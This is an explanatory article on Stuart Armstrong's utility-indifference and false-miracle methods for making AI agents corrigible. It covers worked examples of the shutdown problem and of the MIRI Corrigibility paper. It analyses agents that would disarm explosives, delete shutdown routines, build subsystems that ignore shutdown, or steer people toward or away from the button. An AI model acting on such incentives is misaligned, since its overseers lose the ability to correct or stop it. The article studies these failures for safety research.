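# Armstrong's equivalence between utility indifference and altered probabilities in AI corrigibility

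## The shutdown problem and Armstrong's two proposals

Utility indifference is a method for controlling an artificial agent by adjusting its utility function, the rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, so that the agent gains nothing by making a chosen event more or less likely. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed it in 2010 as a way to stop an agent from disabling the means of its own destruction. In early 2015 he added a second method, the false miracle, which makes an agent act as if a nearly impossible event had happened while its beliefs stay true. Armstrong connected the two methods in a short post of 27 March 2015, *Utility vs Probability*, by showing that a change to an agent's utilities can have exactly the same effect on its behaviour as a change to its probabilities.

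The algebra takes only a few lines, but it matters because researchers have found several ways in which indifference methods misfire. If an indifferent agent acts just like an agent with distorted beliefs, some of these failures may affect every method of this kind, while others may be specific to the constructions that were tried.

### Expected utility, conditional probability and odds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability that the act will lead to each one. For example, an agent must send a parcel by road or by rail, and it snows on one day in four. The road has a utility of 8 on a clear day and 0 in snow, and rail has a utility of 5 in any weather. The expected utility of the road is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 0 = 6, and that of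 rail is 5, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the road.

Suppose the barometer falls on 30 days out of 100, and snow follows on 20 of those 30. The conditional probability of snow given a falling barometer, written P(snow | falling), is 20/30, or two thirds. On those days the road is worth only about 2.7, so the agent switches to rail.

Odds express a probability as a ratio. A probability of one quarter is odds of 1:3, and two thirds is odds of 2:1, so the falling barometer multiplied the odds of snow by six. Doubling the odds raises the probability less than doubling the probability itself would. Odds of 1:3 become 2:3, a probability of 0.4, whereas doubling one quarter gives 0.5.

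Adding 100 to the utility of every outcome would change none of these choices, since road would still score one point higher than rail on an ordinary day. Adding 100 only to the outcomes with snow would give an agent that can influence the weather a reason to make it snow.

### Why a utility maximiser resists shutdown

An agent of this kind needs no instinct for survival to resist its off-switch. Say it makes paperclips, and expects to make 1,000 if it keeps running and 50 if someone switches it off tonight. Any plan that lowers the chance of a switch-off by ten percentage points is then worth 95 paperclips to it. The shutdown problem is the problem of designing a useful agent that shuts down on command and tries neither to prevent nor to cause the command. It is one part of the wider problem of making agents corrigible, which means that they accept correction or shutdown and do not work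 to prevent it. (Nate Soares and colleagues, Armstrong among them, introduced that term in a 2015 paper.)

Arbital's online reference article *Utility indifference* explains why two obvious fixes fail. In the first, a programmer writes a shutdown routine into the agent's code and leaves its goal alone. An agent that understands its code well enough to predict how the routine affects future paperclips then has a reason to delete the routine, and perhaps to hide the deletion. In the second, the programmer changes the goal, giving the agent its normal utility function in worlds where nobody presses the button and a "suspend" utility function, which rewards a quiet halt, in worlds where somebody does. This agent has a reason to keep its shutdown routine, but the two functions will almost never give the same expected utility. If the agent expects 100 from normal work and 30 from suspension, it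 has a reason to stop its operators from pressing the button. If it expects 150 from suspension, it has a reason to press the button itself or persuade the operators to press it.

Changing an agent's goals raises the same difficulty. An agent that values paperclips expects that a future version of itself with different values would make few of them, so it will steer the process that picks its future values if it can. Armstrong (2015) called this steering "motivated value selection", which is also the paper's title, and adapted the idea he had published five years earlier to deal with it.

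### The 2010 report

That idea comes from a five-page technical report, *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which Arbital credits as the first technical proposal for solving any part of corrigibility, though not a successful one. The report starts from a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. This achieves little against a very intelligent AI, which only has to gain control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it defects. But if the AI were indifferent to whether the explosives went off and decided to defect, it would most likely leave them alone, since a plan without that extra step is simpler and less likely to fail.

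Armstrong uses a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, to make the AI indifferent between being destroyed and defecting successfully. X has two results, X = 1 and X = 0. The designers connect the explosives to X so that X very probably sets them off. Then they make the AI indifferent to the result of X, which they can do without understanding the rest of its utility function u. Giving destruction the same utility as successful defection directly would require knowing what utility the AI assigns to defection, and designers who knew that would simply set it to zero.

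The construction begins by grouping possible worlds by their history up to the moment of X. Let E be one such group, the set of all worlds that share a single history. X splits it into E₁, where X = 1, and E₀, where X = 0. Write U(E₁) for the agent's expected utility given that it is in E₁, and U(E₀) likewise. The new utility function v equals u everywhere except in the worlds where X = 1, and there

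$$v = u - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

The added amount, U(E₀) − U(E₁), is a compensating term that exactly offsets what the agent expects to gain or lose when X comes out as 1. The average of v over E₁ is therefore U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀), the same as its average over E₀.

Suppose the explosives detonate if X = 1, which has probability 0.9. The AI expects a utility of 10 if they detonate and 100 if they do not. It can disarm them beforehand, but the effort lowers its utility by 1.

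| History before X | U if X = 1 | U if X = 0 | Expected u | Added where X = 1 | Expected v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives left alone | 10 | 100 | 19 | 90 | 100 |
| Explosives disarmed | 99 | 99 | 99 | 0 | 99 |

Under u the AI disarms the explosives, for a gain of 80, but under v it leaves them alone, because disarming would lose it a point with no benefit. Under v it also gains nothing by tampering with X. Cutting the probability of X = 1 from 0.9 to 0.1 would raise its expected u from 19 to 91 but leave its expected v at 100.

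The compensation is the same for every world within E₁, so the AI keeps its preferences among those worlds. For example, if half of them leave a backup copy running (utility 20) and the other half leave nothing (utility 0), then v gives them 110 and 90, and the AI still prefers the backup by 20 points. But the compensation differs between histories, and is 90 in the first row and 0 in the second. A flat bonus of 90 for every world where X = 1 would have made the disarmed history very attractive to the AI.

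The expected v of any history is its U(E₀), so before X the AI ranks its options as a u-maximiser would if it were sure that X would be 0. It plans as if the explosives were duds, even though it knows they will very probably go off. Armstrong (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, calls this "effective disbelief", which means acting as if an event were impossible without believing that it is.

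Armstrong chose a quantum measurement because its probability stays fixed, whereas an AI may learn more about an ordinary uncertain event and revise its estimate. If the AI worked out in advance that X could not come out as 0, it would have to calculate U(E₀), the average utility of a set of impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero. He also thought humans were unlikely to manage to sort worlds into histories. The AI would do it better, but giving it the job is itself risky. The sorting can start coarse, because an AI that cannot yet tell two histories apart can use one compensating term for both and split it later without making its earlier calculations wrong. Overseers with a cruder version of the utility function can also check that the two sides of X still balance.

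Armstrong was more worried about self-improvement. He expected an AI with an indifferent utility function to replace that function only with another indifferent one, as long as nothing in its surroundings penalised indifference, but he had no proof. Such an AI might also undermine the scheme from outside, for example by raising the utility of defection in worlds where X never happens.

### The false miracle

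The 2010 method makes an agent disregard one result of a random event. Five years later, Armstrong took up the harder problem of building an AI that acts as if an event were almost certain when its builders correctly believe it is almost impossible. The AI is much smarter than its builders and knows everything they know, and it must still react sensibly when the event fails to occur.

His answer uses a signal travelling down a wire through a noisy gas. The signal nearly always gets through, but very rarely the random motion of the molecules erases it and writes another, random signal in its place. Armstrong calls this a thermodynamic miracle, and he assumes that the AI can neither cause one nor make one more likely. The builders then give the AI a utility function that equals a constant C in every world without a miracle at that point in the wire, and equals the AI's ordinary utility u in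 worlds with one.

A second AI sits at the far end of the wire and switches on only if it receives one particular 100-digit binary code. If it receives any other signal, it erases itself. The builders send the ON code. The first AI has true beliefs, so it expects the code to arrive. But its choices affect its utility only in worlds where the gas has replaced the code with 100 random digits, which have a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of matching the ON code. The first AI therefore acts as if the code will almost certainly not arrive.

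Suppose the first AI must prepare either to work alone or to share the work with the second AI. Preparing to work alone is worth 10 if the second AI stays off and 0 if it comes on, and these values are reversed for preparing to share. An ordinary maximiser would prepare to share. Let the chance of a miracle be one in a million and C be 5. Preparing to work alone then has an expected utility of 5.000005, and preparing to share has 4.999995. This tiny gap is the only difference between the options, so the first AI, as a maximiser, prepares to work alone.

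The code then arrives, as everyone expected. What the AI now sees fits two kinds of world. In one, the signal simply got through, and the AI's utility is C whatever it does. In the other, a miracle overwrote ON with another ON. The AI acts as if the miracle happened, so it now behaves as if the second AI were certainly running. It drops its earlier plan and prepares to share the work.

The AI followed the earlier plan, even though it could foresee this reversal from the start, because a reversal is very unlikely in the worlds where its choices matter. If ε is the chance of a miracle, the worlds in which its choices matter and it has to reverse itself have a total probability of ε × 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The worlds in which its choices matter and no reversal comes have a total probability of ε × (1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰), about 10³⁰ times as much. Nearly all the reversals happen in worlds where nothing the AI does can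 affect its utility.

In a follow-up post Armstrong reduced the scheme to one expression. With X now standing for the miracle and A for the other relevant facts, including what the AI does, the AI maximises

$$P(\neg X)\,C + P(X)\,u(X, A).$$

The AI cannot influence P(X), and C is a constant, so maximising this sum is the same as maximising u(X, A). Neither the value of C nor the probability of the miracle affects the AI's choice, provided that probability is not zero.

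By changing what is at the end of the wire, builders could in principle make an AI act on almost any assumption. Armstrong saw two practical difficulties. The definition of a thermodynamic miracle has to be precise enough to ensure that the AI cannot cause one, and the AI will plan for a world in which a real miracle has occurred, including whatever people would do on discovering it. He also sketched a version without the gas, in which a predictor asks the AI to rate the likelihood of each possible 100-digit string. The predictor then sends the string the AI rated least likely, or the first in order if there is a tie. The AI has to rate all the strings equally, but the builders know that the string will be all zeros. Armstrong trusted the physical version more because he was less sure that the AI could not evade the computational one.

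### Why not plant a false belief?

In 2010, Armstrong considered a seemingly simpler approach, making the AI believe that the explosives are duds, in a reply under *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, the companion post to his report. He wrote that changing the AI's prior, the probabilities it starts from, would have the same effect, but the AI would then believe impossible things. A superintelligence could work out that humans had influenced its prior, and why. It might conclude that this makes it less effective, and since it would still prefer X = 0 to X = 1, it might act to change the prior back. In *Utility vs Probability*, he gave the reason for avoiding this approach, which is that false beliefs "may not be stable".

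A commenter asked Armstrong how one method could be dangerous and the other safe if both produce identical behaviour in every case. He conceded that his real reason was that the false-belief schemes he had heard of "all seemed to fail". He then offered a better reason, that changing one probability means changing all the related ones to match, whereas a change of utilities is automatically consistent. The commenter replied that multiplying the probability of every world in which X is true by the same factor also keeps everything consistent, exactly as if the AI had observed evidence for X.

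The critic seems right about consistency, but two differences remain. The first is that an agent that assigns an event zero probability has no rule for what to believe once the event occurs, while an agent with altered utilities and true beliefs carries on as usual. Armstrong hinted at this when he said that "I am in an impossible world" sounded more dangerous than being in a world one cannot improve or worsen. The second difference, from 2010, is that an agent that learns where its prior came from may have grounds to doubt it, because beliefs can be wrong. Learning where its utility function came from gives it no comparable grounds, because it judges any change to its utilities by the ones it already has. It is uncertain how much protection this gives in a system that rewrites itself, as Armstrong's own worries about self-improvement show.

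### The 2015 synthesis

The false miracle was one of sixteen ideas that Armstrong brought back from a two-day solitary "AI control retreat". He listed them on 5 March in *New(ish) AI control ideas* (Armstrong, 2015), with false miracles among those he thought most important or most developed. He posted the construction the same day, and the follow-up with the equation was out by 21 March. He posted *Utility vs Probability* six days after that and added it to the list.

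Armstrong claims that changing only the utility function of an agent with utility function u and probabilities P can make it behave as if it had kept u and adopted different probabilities P′. He derives this by doubling the odds of an event that the agent cannot affect. He treats utility indifference and false miracles as the special cases in which the multiplier is zero and the odds go to zero or infinity.

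## Multiplying utilities to imitate changed beliefs

Let X be an event that the agent cannot affect, and write ¬X for "X does not happen". If an action a has expected utility u(a|X) when X happens and u(a|¬X) when it does not, its overall expected utility is P(X)u(a|X) + P(¬X)u(a|¬X). To double the odds of X, double the weight on the first term, then divide by the new total weight so that the probabilities again add up to one:

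$$\frac{2P(X)\,u(a|X) + P(\neg X)\,u(a|\neg X)}{2P(X) + P(\neg X)}.$$

Now leave the probabilities alone and double the utility of every outcome in the worlds where X happens. The expected utility of a becomes

$$P(X)\cdot 2u(a|X) + P(\neg X)\,u(a|\neg X),$$

which is the top of the fraction above. The bottom of the fraction, the normaliser 2P(X) + P(¬X), is the same positive number for every action, so dividing by it cannot change which action comes out best. Armstrong's derivation in *Utility vs Probability* compares two actions, but the argument works for any number of them.

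For example, let P(X) be 0.2. Action A yields a utility of 10 if X happens and 0 otherwise, while action B yields 3 in either case. Doubling the odds of X takes them from 1:4 to 2:4, a probability of one third. Doubling the utilities in X-worlds instead raises A's utility there to 20 and B's to 6.

| | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 2 | 3 | −1 |
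| Odds of X doubled | 3.33 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Utilities in X-worlds doubled | 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

Either change makes the agent switch from B to A. A's lead over B differs between the two cases by a factor of 1.2, the normaliser (2 × 0.2 + 0.8). Halving the utilities in the ¬X-worlds would also work, since only the ratio between the two multipliers matters.

The same method can imitate any redistribution of probability among worlds the agent considers possible. Multiplying the utilities in a world by P′/P makes the agent act as if that world had probability P′ when it believes the probability is P. This fails only if P is zero and P′ is not, because no multiplier can give weight to a world the agent is certain will not occur. For the same reason, the false miracle needed a miracle with some chance of happening.

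### When the agent learns more

The match still holds after new evidence because Bayes' rule also works by multiplication. Evidence multiplies the odds of X by the ratio of its probability if X happens to its probability if X does not, and the extra factor of two can be applied before or after with the same result. If the agent sees something half as likely under X as under ¬X, the true odds fall from 1:4 to 1:8, and the doubled odds from 1:2 to 1:4. The agent with doubled odds now gives X a probability of 0.2 and values A at 2 and B at 3, so it goes back to B. The agent with doubled utilities gives X its true probability of one ninth and values A at 2.22 and B at 3.33, so it also goes back to B. The normaliser falls from 1.2 to 1.11, but it is still the same for both actions and so doesn't affect which one the agent prefers.

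In a follow-up post, *Utility, probability and false beliefs* (2015), Armstrong describes such an agent as receiving a single artificial update and then learning normally. Suppose X is the event that a coin lands heads on its next toss. If the agent studies the coin until it is sure the coin is fair, it will still act as if heads were twice as likely as tails. If it finds that the coin favours tails by two to one, it will act as if the coin were fair. Evidence about the coin never removes this distortion, whereas it would eventually correct an agent that started with a mistaken belief about the coin's bias.

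The distortion also affects the agent's bets about the causes of X. Suppose somebody picks one of two coins at random and tosses it. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. An agent with doubled utility in heads-worlds will bet as if the coin that favours heads had a 63% chance of being picked, although it knows the chance is 50%. Armstrong gives a more complicated utility function that prevents this by dividing the utility in each world by the probability of the toss's result, given the history before the toss. An agent with this function weighs the choice of coin correctly and applies the builders' chosen odds only to the toss. However, the builders' formula then depends on the agent's probabilities.

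### Multiplying by zero

In the example, if the multiplier for X-worlds is zero, A is worth 0 and B is worth 2.4. The agent chooses as if it were certain that X would not happen, which is effective disbelief in X. If the multiplier for ¬X-worlds is zero instead, A is worth 2 and B is worth 0.6, and the agent chooses as if X were certain.

The false miracle, one of Armstrong's two special cases, fits this description well, since its constant C could just as well be zero. The other, utility indifference, fits less exactly, because its compensating term keeps the agent's preferences among the worlds where X = 1, whereas a multiplier of zero would erase them. If X has the same probability after every history, an indifferent agent and one with a zero multiplier make the same choices before X. If X then comes out as 1, the indifferent agent resumes its ordinary goals, while the other no longer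 cares what happens.

An agent whose utility is multiplied by zero if an event happens would value all its actions equally once it became certain of that event. But an agent can rarely rule out every error in its observations, so both this agent and its counterpart with a false belief would choose actions based on the small remaining chance that the event had not happened.

Armstrong's post *JFK was not assassinated* describes an agent of the second sort, which assigns zero prior probability to President Kennedy's assassination. If it ran security in Dallas, it would send the Secret Service home. After the shooting, it would conclude that the films were fake and the body was a double's. But its search for the conspirators would keep failing, so it would come to expect the next piece of evidence to support the official story too. It might end up believing in a single undetectable miracle,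 and by then it would make almost the same forecasts as anyone else.

By the equivalence, an agent with true beliefs would behave in the same way if its utility were constant in every world where someone assassinated Kennedy, assuming it could not affect whether the assassination happened. It would not believe in the conspiracy, but it would still spend resources investigating it, because its actions could raise its utility only in worlds with a conspiracy or a miracle. An agent can therefore have true beliefs and still not behave sensibly.

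The choice of event matters more. Armstrong's example is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whose builders want it to act as if nobody will read its answer. This should change how it plans for the future but not how it treats the past. If an answer could go unread only because something strange was already true of the world, the oracle would act as if that strange thing were true. Sending the answer over a noisy wire avoids this, because random noise can erase a message in an otherwise ordinary world.

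### Utility changes that no belief can imitate

However, not every change in utilities can be imitated by a change in probabilities. Changing probabilities alters how much each world counts without altering which action is best within it. Suppose the builders swap the payoffs in X-worlds, so that A is worth 3 there and B is worth 10. Once this agent learns that X has happened, it chooses B, whereas an agent with the original utilities chooses A, whatever nonzero probability it gave X beforehand. Multiplying utilities by a negative number also has no equivalent change in probabilities, because probabilities cannot be negative.

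One commenter on *Utility vs Probability* asked whether the method could redescribe any agent with different values as an agent with the "correct" values and false beliefs. Armstrong answered that this would not be easy, since turning a maximiser of a complex u into a minimiser, for example, would mean "redefining the entire universe".

With three or more actions, a change in utilities can be impossible to imitate with a new probability for X, even if it preserves the actions' order. If actions A, B and C are worth 10, 3 and 0 in X-worlds, raising B to 9 shrinks A's lead over B from 7 to 1 but widens B's lead over C from 3 to 9. A new probability for X can't reproduce this because it would give both gaps more weight or both less.

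Another commenter on *Utility vs Probability*, who had been about to publish a similar idea, put the question into matrix form. There are n possible worlds, m outcomes and two actions. Utility depends only on the outcome, so the agent values an outcome equally whether or not X happened. The matrix M has a row for each world and a column for each outcome. Each entry is the probability of that outcome in that world under action 1, minus its probability under action 0. Multiplying M by the vector u of outcome utilities gives Mu, which lists how much better action 1 is than action 0 in each world. Multiplying each entry of Mu by the prior probability of its world gives p ∗ Mu, which the commenter calls the policy.

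Whatever the agent observes, it weights the entries of this vector by how likely the observation was in each world, adds them up, and takes action 1 if the sum is positive. Two agents with the same policy vector therefore behave alike whatever they observe. For an agent with beliefs p′ to imitate one with beliefs p and utilities u, it needs utilities u′ such that

$$p' * Mu' = p * Mu.$$

The commenter concludes that M must have a right inverse, and expects that it usually will because there are more possible worlds than outcomes. This seems backwards. An n × m matrix has a right inverse only if its n rows are linearly independent, which requires at least as many outcomes as worlds. Here it requires more outcomes than worlds, because each row is the difference between two probability distributions and so sums to zero. A right inverse is not always needed, since u′ = u works for any M when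 p′ = p. But when worlds outnumber outcomes, most changes of belief cannot be imitated by a change in utilities of this restricted kind.

The difficulty appears in a bet where one action wins if X happens, the other wins if it does not, and P(X) is 0.4. An agent whose odds for X were doubled from 2:3 to 4:3 would bet on X. But if the only outcomes are winning and losing, the builders can adjust only how much better winning is than losing, and any agent that prefers winning will still bet against X.

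The difficulty disappears if utility can depend on X itself. The builders can then value winning at 2 if X happens and at 1 if it does not, which makes betting on X worth 0.8 and betting against it worth 0.6. Armstrong's u′ depends on X, so his result stands. The commenter was right, though, that changed beliefs cannot imitate a utility change that reverses which action is better in some possible world.

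### Events the agent cannot rig

The normaliser cancels only because the agent's choices do not affect the probability of X. Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke made this condition precise in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. Their agent takes turns observing and acting, and its policy is the rule by which it picks actions given its history. They call an event unriggable if, after any history, its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on. The agent may still learn about the event. For example, tomorrow's weather is unriggable for a robot that can read a forecast but cannot seed clouds.

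Their Theorem 13 concerns an agent that maximises a reward R and acts as if an unriggable event Z were impossible. It states that this agent behaves exactly like one with true beliefs whose reward is a constant c if Z happens and R if it does not. The proof is the same as for the false miracle, applied after each history. If q is the probability that Z will not happen, and W is the reward that a policy can expect in that case, the disbelieving agent maximises W and the agent with true beliefs maximises

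$$(1-q)\,c + qW.$$

Z is unriggable, so q is the same for every policy, and both agents make the same choices as long as q is above zero. If the agent could change q, it might gain by making Z more or less likely, and the proof would fail.

The paper illustrates this with a robot at a concert venue, which gives wristbands to people it thinks are old enough to drink and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. It earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, and loses 1 when a human check finds that it made the wrong decision about a wristband. Humans check only one person in a hundred, so the robot does best by giving everyone a wristband, which earns it an average of 0.99 per person, compared with about 0.50 for going by appearance.

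To correct this, the designers let Z be the event that no human checks, and set the reward to zero whenever Z happens. The robot still assigns a low probability to checks, but it acts as if a human always checked. Half the people at the concert are of age. Two thirds of them look old enough, as do one third of the people who are underage. Giving a wristband to somebody who looks too young therefore has an expected reward of −1/3, while refusing has an expected reward of 0, so the robot refuses.

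### Choices alone cannot reveal beliefs

Decision theorists had known for decades that beliefs and utilities can substitute for each other, and regarded this as a measurement problem. Economists usually infer a person's beliefs from the bets they accept, which works only if a given sum of money is worth the same to that person whatever happens. If its value depends on what happens, the person's utility is called state-dependent.

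*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) adapts an example from letters between Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage. A woman believes her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together. If it would be worth twice as much, she should pay up to about $18 for a ticket that pays $100 if he recovers. Someone who valued money equally in both cases would pay that much only if they put his chances at 18%. Doubling the value of money if he recovers therefore affects her bets in the same way as changing her odds from 1:9 to 2:9. An observer who sees only her bets cannot tell whether she values money more if he recovers or thinks his recovery is more likely.

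Nau (2006) points out in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that such scale factors have "exactly the same effects as beliefs". Savage admitted to Aumann that this ambiguity was a serious problem, but said he would live with it until something better came along. According to a later forum post, *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, professional traders often use the ambiguity to simplify the mathematics, by treating losses as more likely than they are.

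Tsakas proposes a way to recover the wife's true belief. Her husband enters a drug trial, and she learns that he has a 50% chance of getting a placebo. She then makes two bets on whether he got the placebo, one that counts only if he recovers and one that counts only if he does not. The value of money is fixed in each case, so her bets reveal her beliefs about the placebo. Together with the announced 50%, these determine her belief about his recovery.

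However, the method depends on her accepting the announced figure. Someone who valued money equally in both cases, but had doubled the probability of every world in which he recovers, would place the same bets. If the drug helps, that person must also think the placebo is less likely than announced. So even from these bets, we can infer one belief only by assuming another.

Some theorists considered the ambiguity harmless because both descriptions predict the same choices. Tsakas replies that people often want to know beliefs for reasons other than predicting choices. For example, an investor who asks a property expert about future house prices wants to know what the expert believes about prices, not whether the expert will buy a house.

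An AI's operators may want its forecasts for similar reasons, and the two kinds of agent have different forecasts. In the example with actions A and B, the agent with doubled utilities still internally estimates the probability of X at 0.2, while the agent with doubled odds estimates it at one third. Operators who can read that estimate directly will get the true figure only from the agent with doubled utilities.

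Asking the agent is less reliable, because answering is also an action. Suppose it earns utility for accurate forecasts, under a scoring rule that normally makes honest reports optimal. If the builders double this utility along with everything else in X-worlds, the agent does best by reporting one third. Its reports will be honest only if something other than the altered utility function determines them.

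Armstrong's reasons for preferring to change utilities also concern how the agent works internally. In *Utility, probability and false beliefs*, he responded to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had asked why he did not simply change the probabilities. Armstrong suggested that the agent might use its probabilities for induction, that false ones might interfere with self-improvement, and that an agent with ordinary probabilities might be easier to correct later. He conceded that the choice was "arguably a matter of taste" for an agent with a simple multiplier.

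## Adding constants when the agent can influence the event

Suppose every outcome is worth 3 to an agent, whether or not X happens, and one of its actions raises the probability of X from 0.2 to 0.3. The agent has no reason to take or avoid this action, whatever it believes about X. But if its builders double the utility of outcomes where X happens, those outcomes are worth 6, and the action raises the agent's expected utility from 3.6 to 3.9.

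An agent with doubled odds adds up the same numbers and then divides by its normaliser, which the action raises from 1.2 to 1.3. Since 3.6/1.2 and 3.9/1.3 both equal 3, this agent remains indifferent. The two kinds of agent now behave differently because the normaliser depends on the action.

The unwanted gain also depends on where the utility scale has its zero, which ought to be arbitrary. Adding the same number to every outcome changes nothing for an ordinary maximiser, but it matters a great deal if the builders do it before doubling:

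| Utility of every outcome before doubling | Expected utility without the action | Expected utility with the action | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 123.6 | 133.9 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | −3.6 | −3.9 | −0.3 |

All four rows describe the same original preferences, yet the doubled agent may work hard to bring X about, ignore it or try to prevent it. As Armstrong points out in *Utility vs Probability*, moving the zero before multiplying is equivalent to adding a constant only in the X-worlds. If the agent cannot affect X, that constant doesn't change its choices, because only the differences in utility between its options within X-worlds matter, and these double wherever the zero is.

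### A constant for each history

Armstrong proposes choosing the constant so that the agent expects the same utility with X as without it. In the example, the builders would subtract 3 from the doubled utility of every X-world. The right constant is a difference between two expected utilities, so the builders need to know the agent's probability estimates to calculate it, whereas they can double a utility function without knowing them.

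A single constant is also not enough. In Armstrong's example, someone the AI dislikes bets on a coin toss. Suppose a lost bet is worth 10 to the AI and a won bet 0, and the person is equally likely to pick either side. Before the person bets, heads and tails are each worth 5 to the AI, so it needs no compensation. After a bet on heads, heads is worth 0 and tails is worth 10, so the AI has a reason to tamper with the coin. To prevent this, the builders must add 10 to heads-worlds after a bet on heads and subtract 10 from them after a bet on tails. They also need a suitable constant for anything else that might happen before the toss, which is why the 2010 formula sorts worlds by their history.

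With these constants, the AI no longer cares how the coin lands, but it does care which side the person bets on. A bet on heads is now worth 10 to the AI whichever way the coin lands, and a bet on tails is worth 0, so it will try to persuade the person to bet on heads. An AI that was certain the coin would land tails would do the same.

### Why indifference is more than multiplication by zero

Armstrong's description of indifference as multiplication by zero gives the right choices before an event with a fixed probability, but it fails if the agent can influence the event. The AI with explosives, for example, expects a utility of 100 if they don't go off. If its utility is zero when they do, and they have a 0.9 chance of going off, its expected utility is 10. Tampering with the trigger to cut that chance to 0.1 would raise its expected utility to 90, whereas the AI with a compensating term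 would gain nothing by tampering.

The difference after the event matters even more for a shutdown button, because an agent that no longer cares what happens has no reason to shut down. A compensating term, by contrast, can hand the agent over to a new goal. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, has an agent maximise u until a signal arrives, and then switches its utility to

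$$v - E(v \mid u \to v) + E(u \mid u \to u).$$

Here u → v means that the change of goal goes through, and u → u means that a very unlikely random event blocks it permanently. The second term subtracts the value the agent expects under its new goal, and the third adds the value it would have expected under the old one. Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely for u before the change and purely for v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

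The agent also plans as if its goal will stay the same, even when it knows the goal will change. Suppose it can gain 5 units of u by acting now or 6 by acting later, after the change. It waits, but never collects the 6 because by then it no longer wants them. An agent convinced that the change would fail would make the same mistake. Armstrong concedes that his agent will sacrifice anything it may value in future for a tiny gain now, and calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", since indifference requires it.

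In *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, Armstrong (2017) later described every indifference result as adding a reward equal to the difference between what the agent expects under its old arrangement and what it expects under its new one. This additive description fits the constructions better than multiplication by zero does.

### A compensating term for the shutdown button

The best-known test of such a term is in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Armstrong co-wrote and which predates *Utility vs Probability*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released *Corrigibility* in October 2014 (MIRI, *New paper*, 2014), and it appeared at a workshop the following January. Its model has three steps. The agent takes a first action a₁, observes whether anyone has pressed its shutdown button, and takes a final action a₂. Its programmers have a utility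 function U_N for normal work and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent solves the shutdown problem, builds only subsystems that also obey the button, and otherwise maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues first try the "suspend" fix, which gives the agent a fixed reward for shutting down after a button press, and prove that it fails if the reward is too low or too high. For example, suppose normal work is worth 100 points, the chance of a press is one half, and the agent can raise or lower that chance by ten percentage points by giving up 1 point of normal work. It will make a press less likely if the reward is below 94, and more likely if the reward is above 104. If it has to give up only 0.1 points, the range of rewards at which it leaves the chance alone shrinks to between 99.4 and 100.4.

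Any positive reward makes shutting down score higher under U_S than carrying on at zero, so U_S alone can't determine how large the reward should be, which is the zero-point problem again. Even a well-chosen reward may soon stop being the right size. For example, an agent that wins a lottery expects more from normal work than before, which gives it a reason to protect itself from the button.

The paper therefore adapts Armstrong's method and recalculates the compensation for each first action:

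$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1].$$

After a press, the agent's utility is U_S + f(a₁). Its first action is already in the past, so f(a₁) is a fixed number and the agent chooses the final action U_S favours, which is to shut down. Before a press, as in the 2010 construction, the agent expects the same utility whether or not a press occurs, here E[U_N | no press; a₁], so it won't sacrifice any utility merely to change the probability of a press.

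Theorem 5 of the paper shows that the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it believed nobody would press the button.

### Subsystems that ignore shutdown

Such an agent neglects everything that matters only after a press. In the paper's example, it is about to write the software for the heavy machinery on a construction project. Suppose that software which halts the machines on command takes slightly more effort, while software without this feature would lead to a disaster if someone pressed the button:

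| Software | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts on command | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Ignores shutdown | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent writes the software that ignores shutdown. It would do so even if the button were almost certain to be pressed, because the compensating term rises by 1,000 to cover the disaster and by another point for the effort saved. More generally, by Theorem 6, the agent always takes the action that is better under U_N when the button is not pressed, however small the advantage and however large the loss under U_S. It would also give up its own shutdown routine for any such advantage. Arbital traces the problem to the minus sign before U_S in the compensating term, and credits the argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, two of the paper's authors. It concludes with the rule "never put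 a negative sign in front of a utility function".

Soares and colleagues state that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but Armstrong seems to disagree. In *Motivated Value Selection*, he writes that the indifference approach still has problems, including the creation of subagents that lack the value-updating component, though he thinks a small tweak may solve them. His formula also subtracts the expected value of v, so any damage to v before the change cancels out in the same way.

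The minus sign produces the failure in these formulas, but removing it would not be enough. An agent that actually believed nobody would ever press the button would also write the cheaper software, since it would see no use for the halting feature. So would an agent whose utility was constant after a press. Any method that makes an agent act exactly as if no press will come therefore has this failure, whether it works through beliefs, multipliers or compensation. The paper acknowledges the conflict between its two aims, which are for the agent to maximise U_N until a press and to spend something on preparing for one.

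### Managing the news

The paper's other main objection concerns an agent and a coin toss. Heads is worth 10 under U_N and tails is worth 0. The agent can just watch the toss, or it can first build an arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Nobody else will press the button.

If the agent only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button when the coin lands tails, the button stays up only on heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. The compensating term raises the value of a press to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. Because the coin is still fair, the agent shuts itself down half the time, and it values each shutdown as highly as a win.

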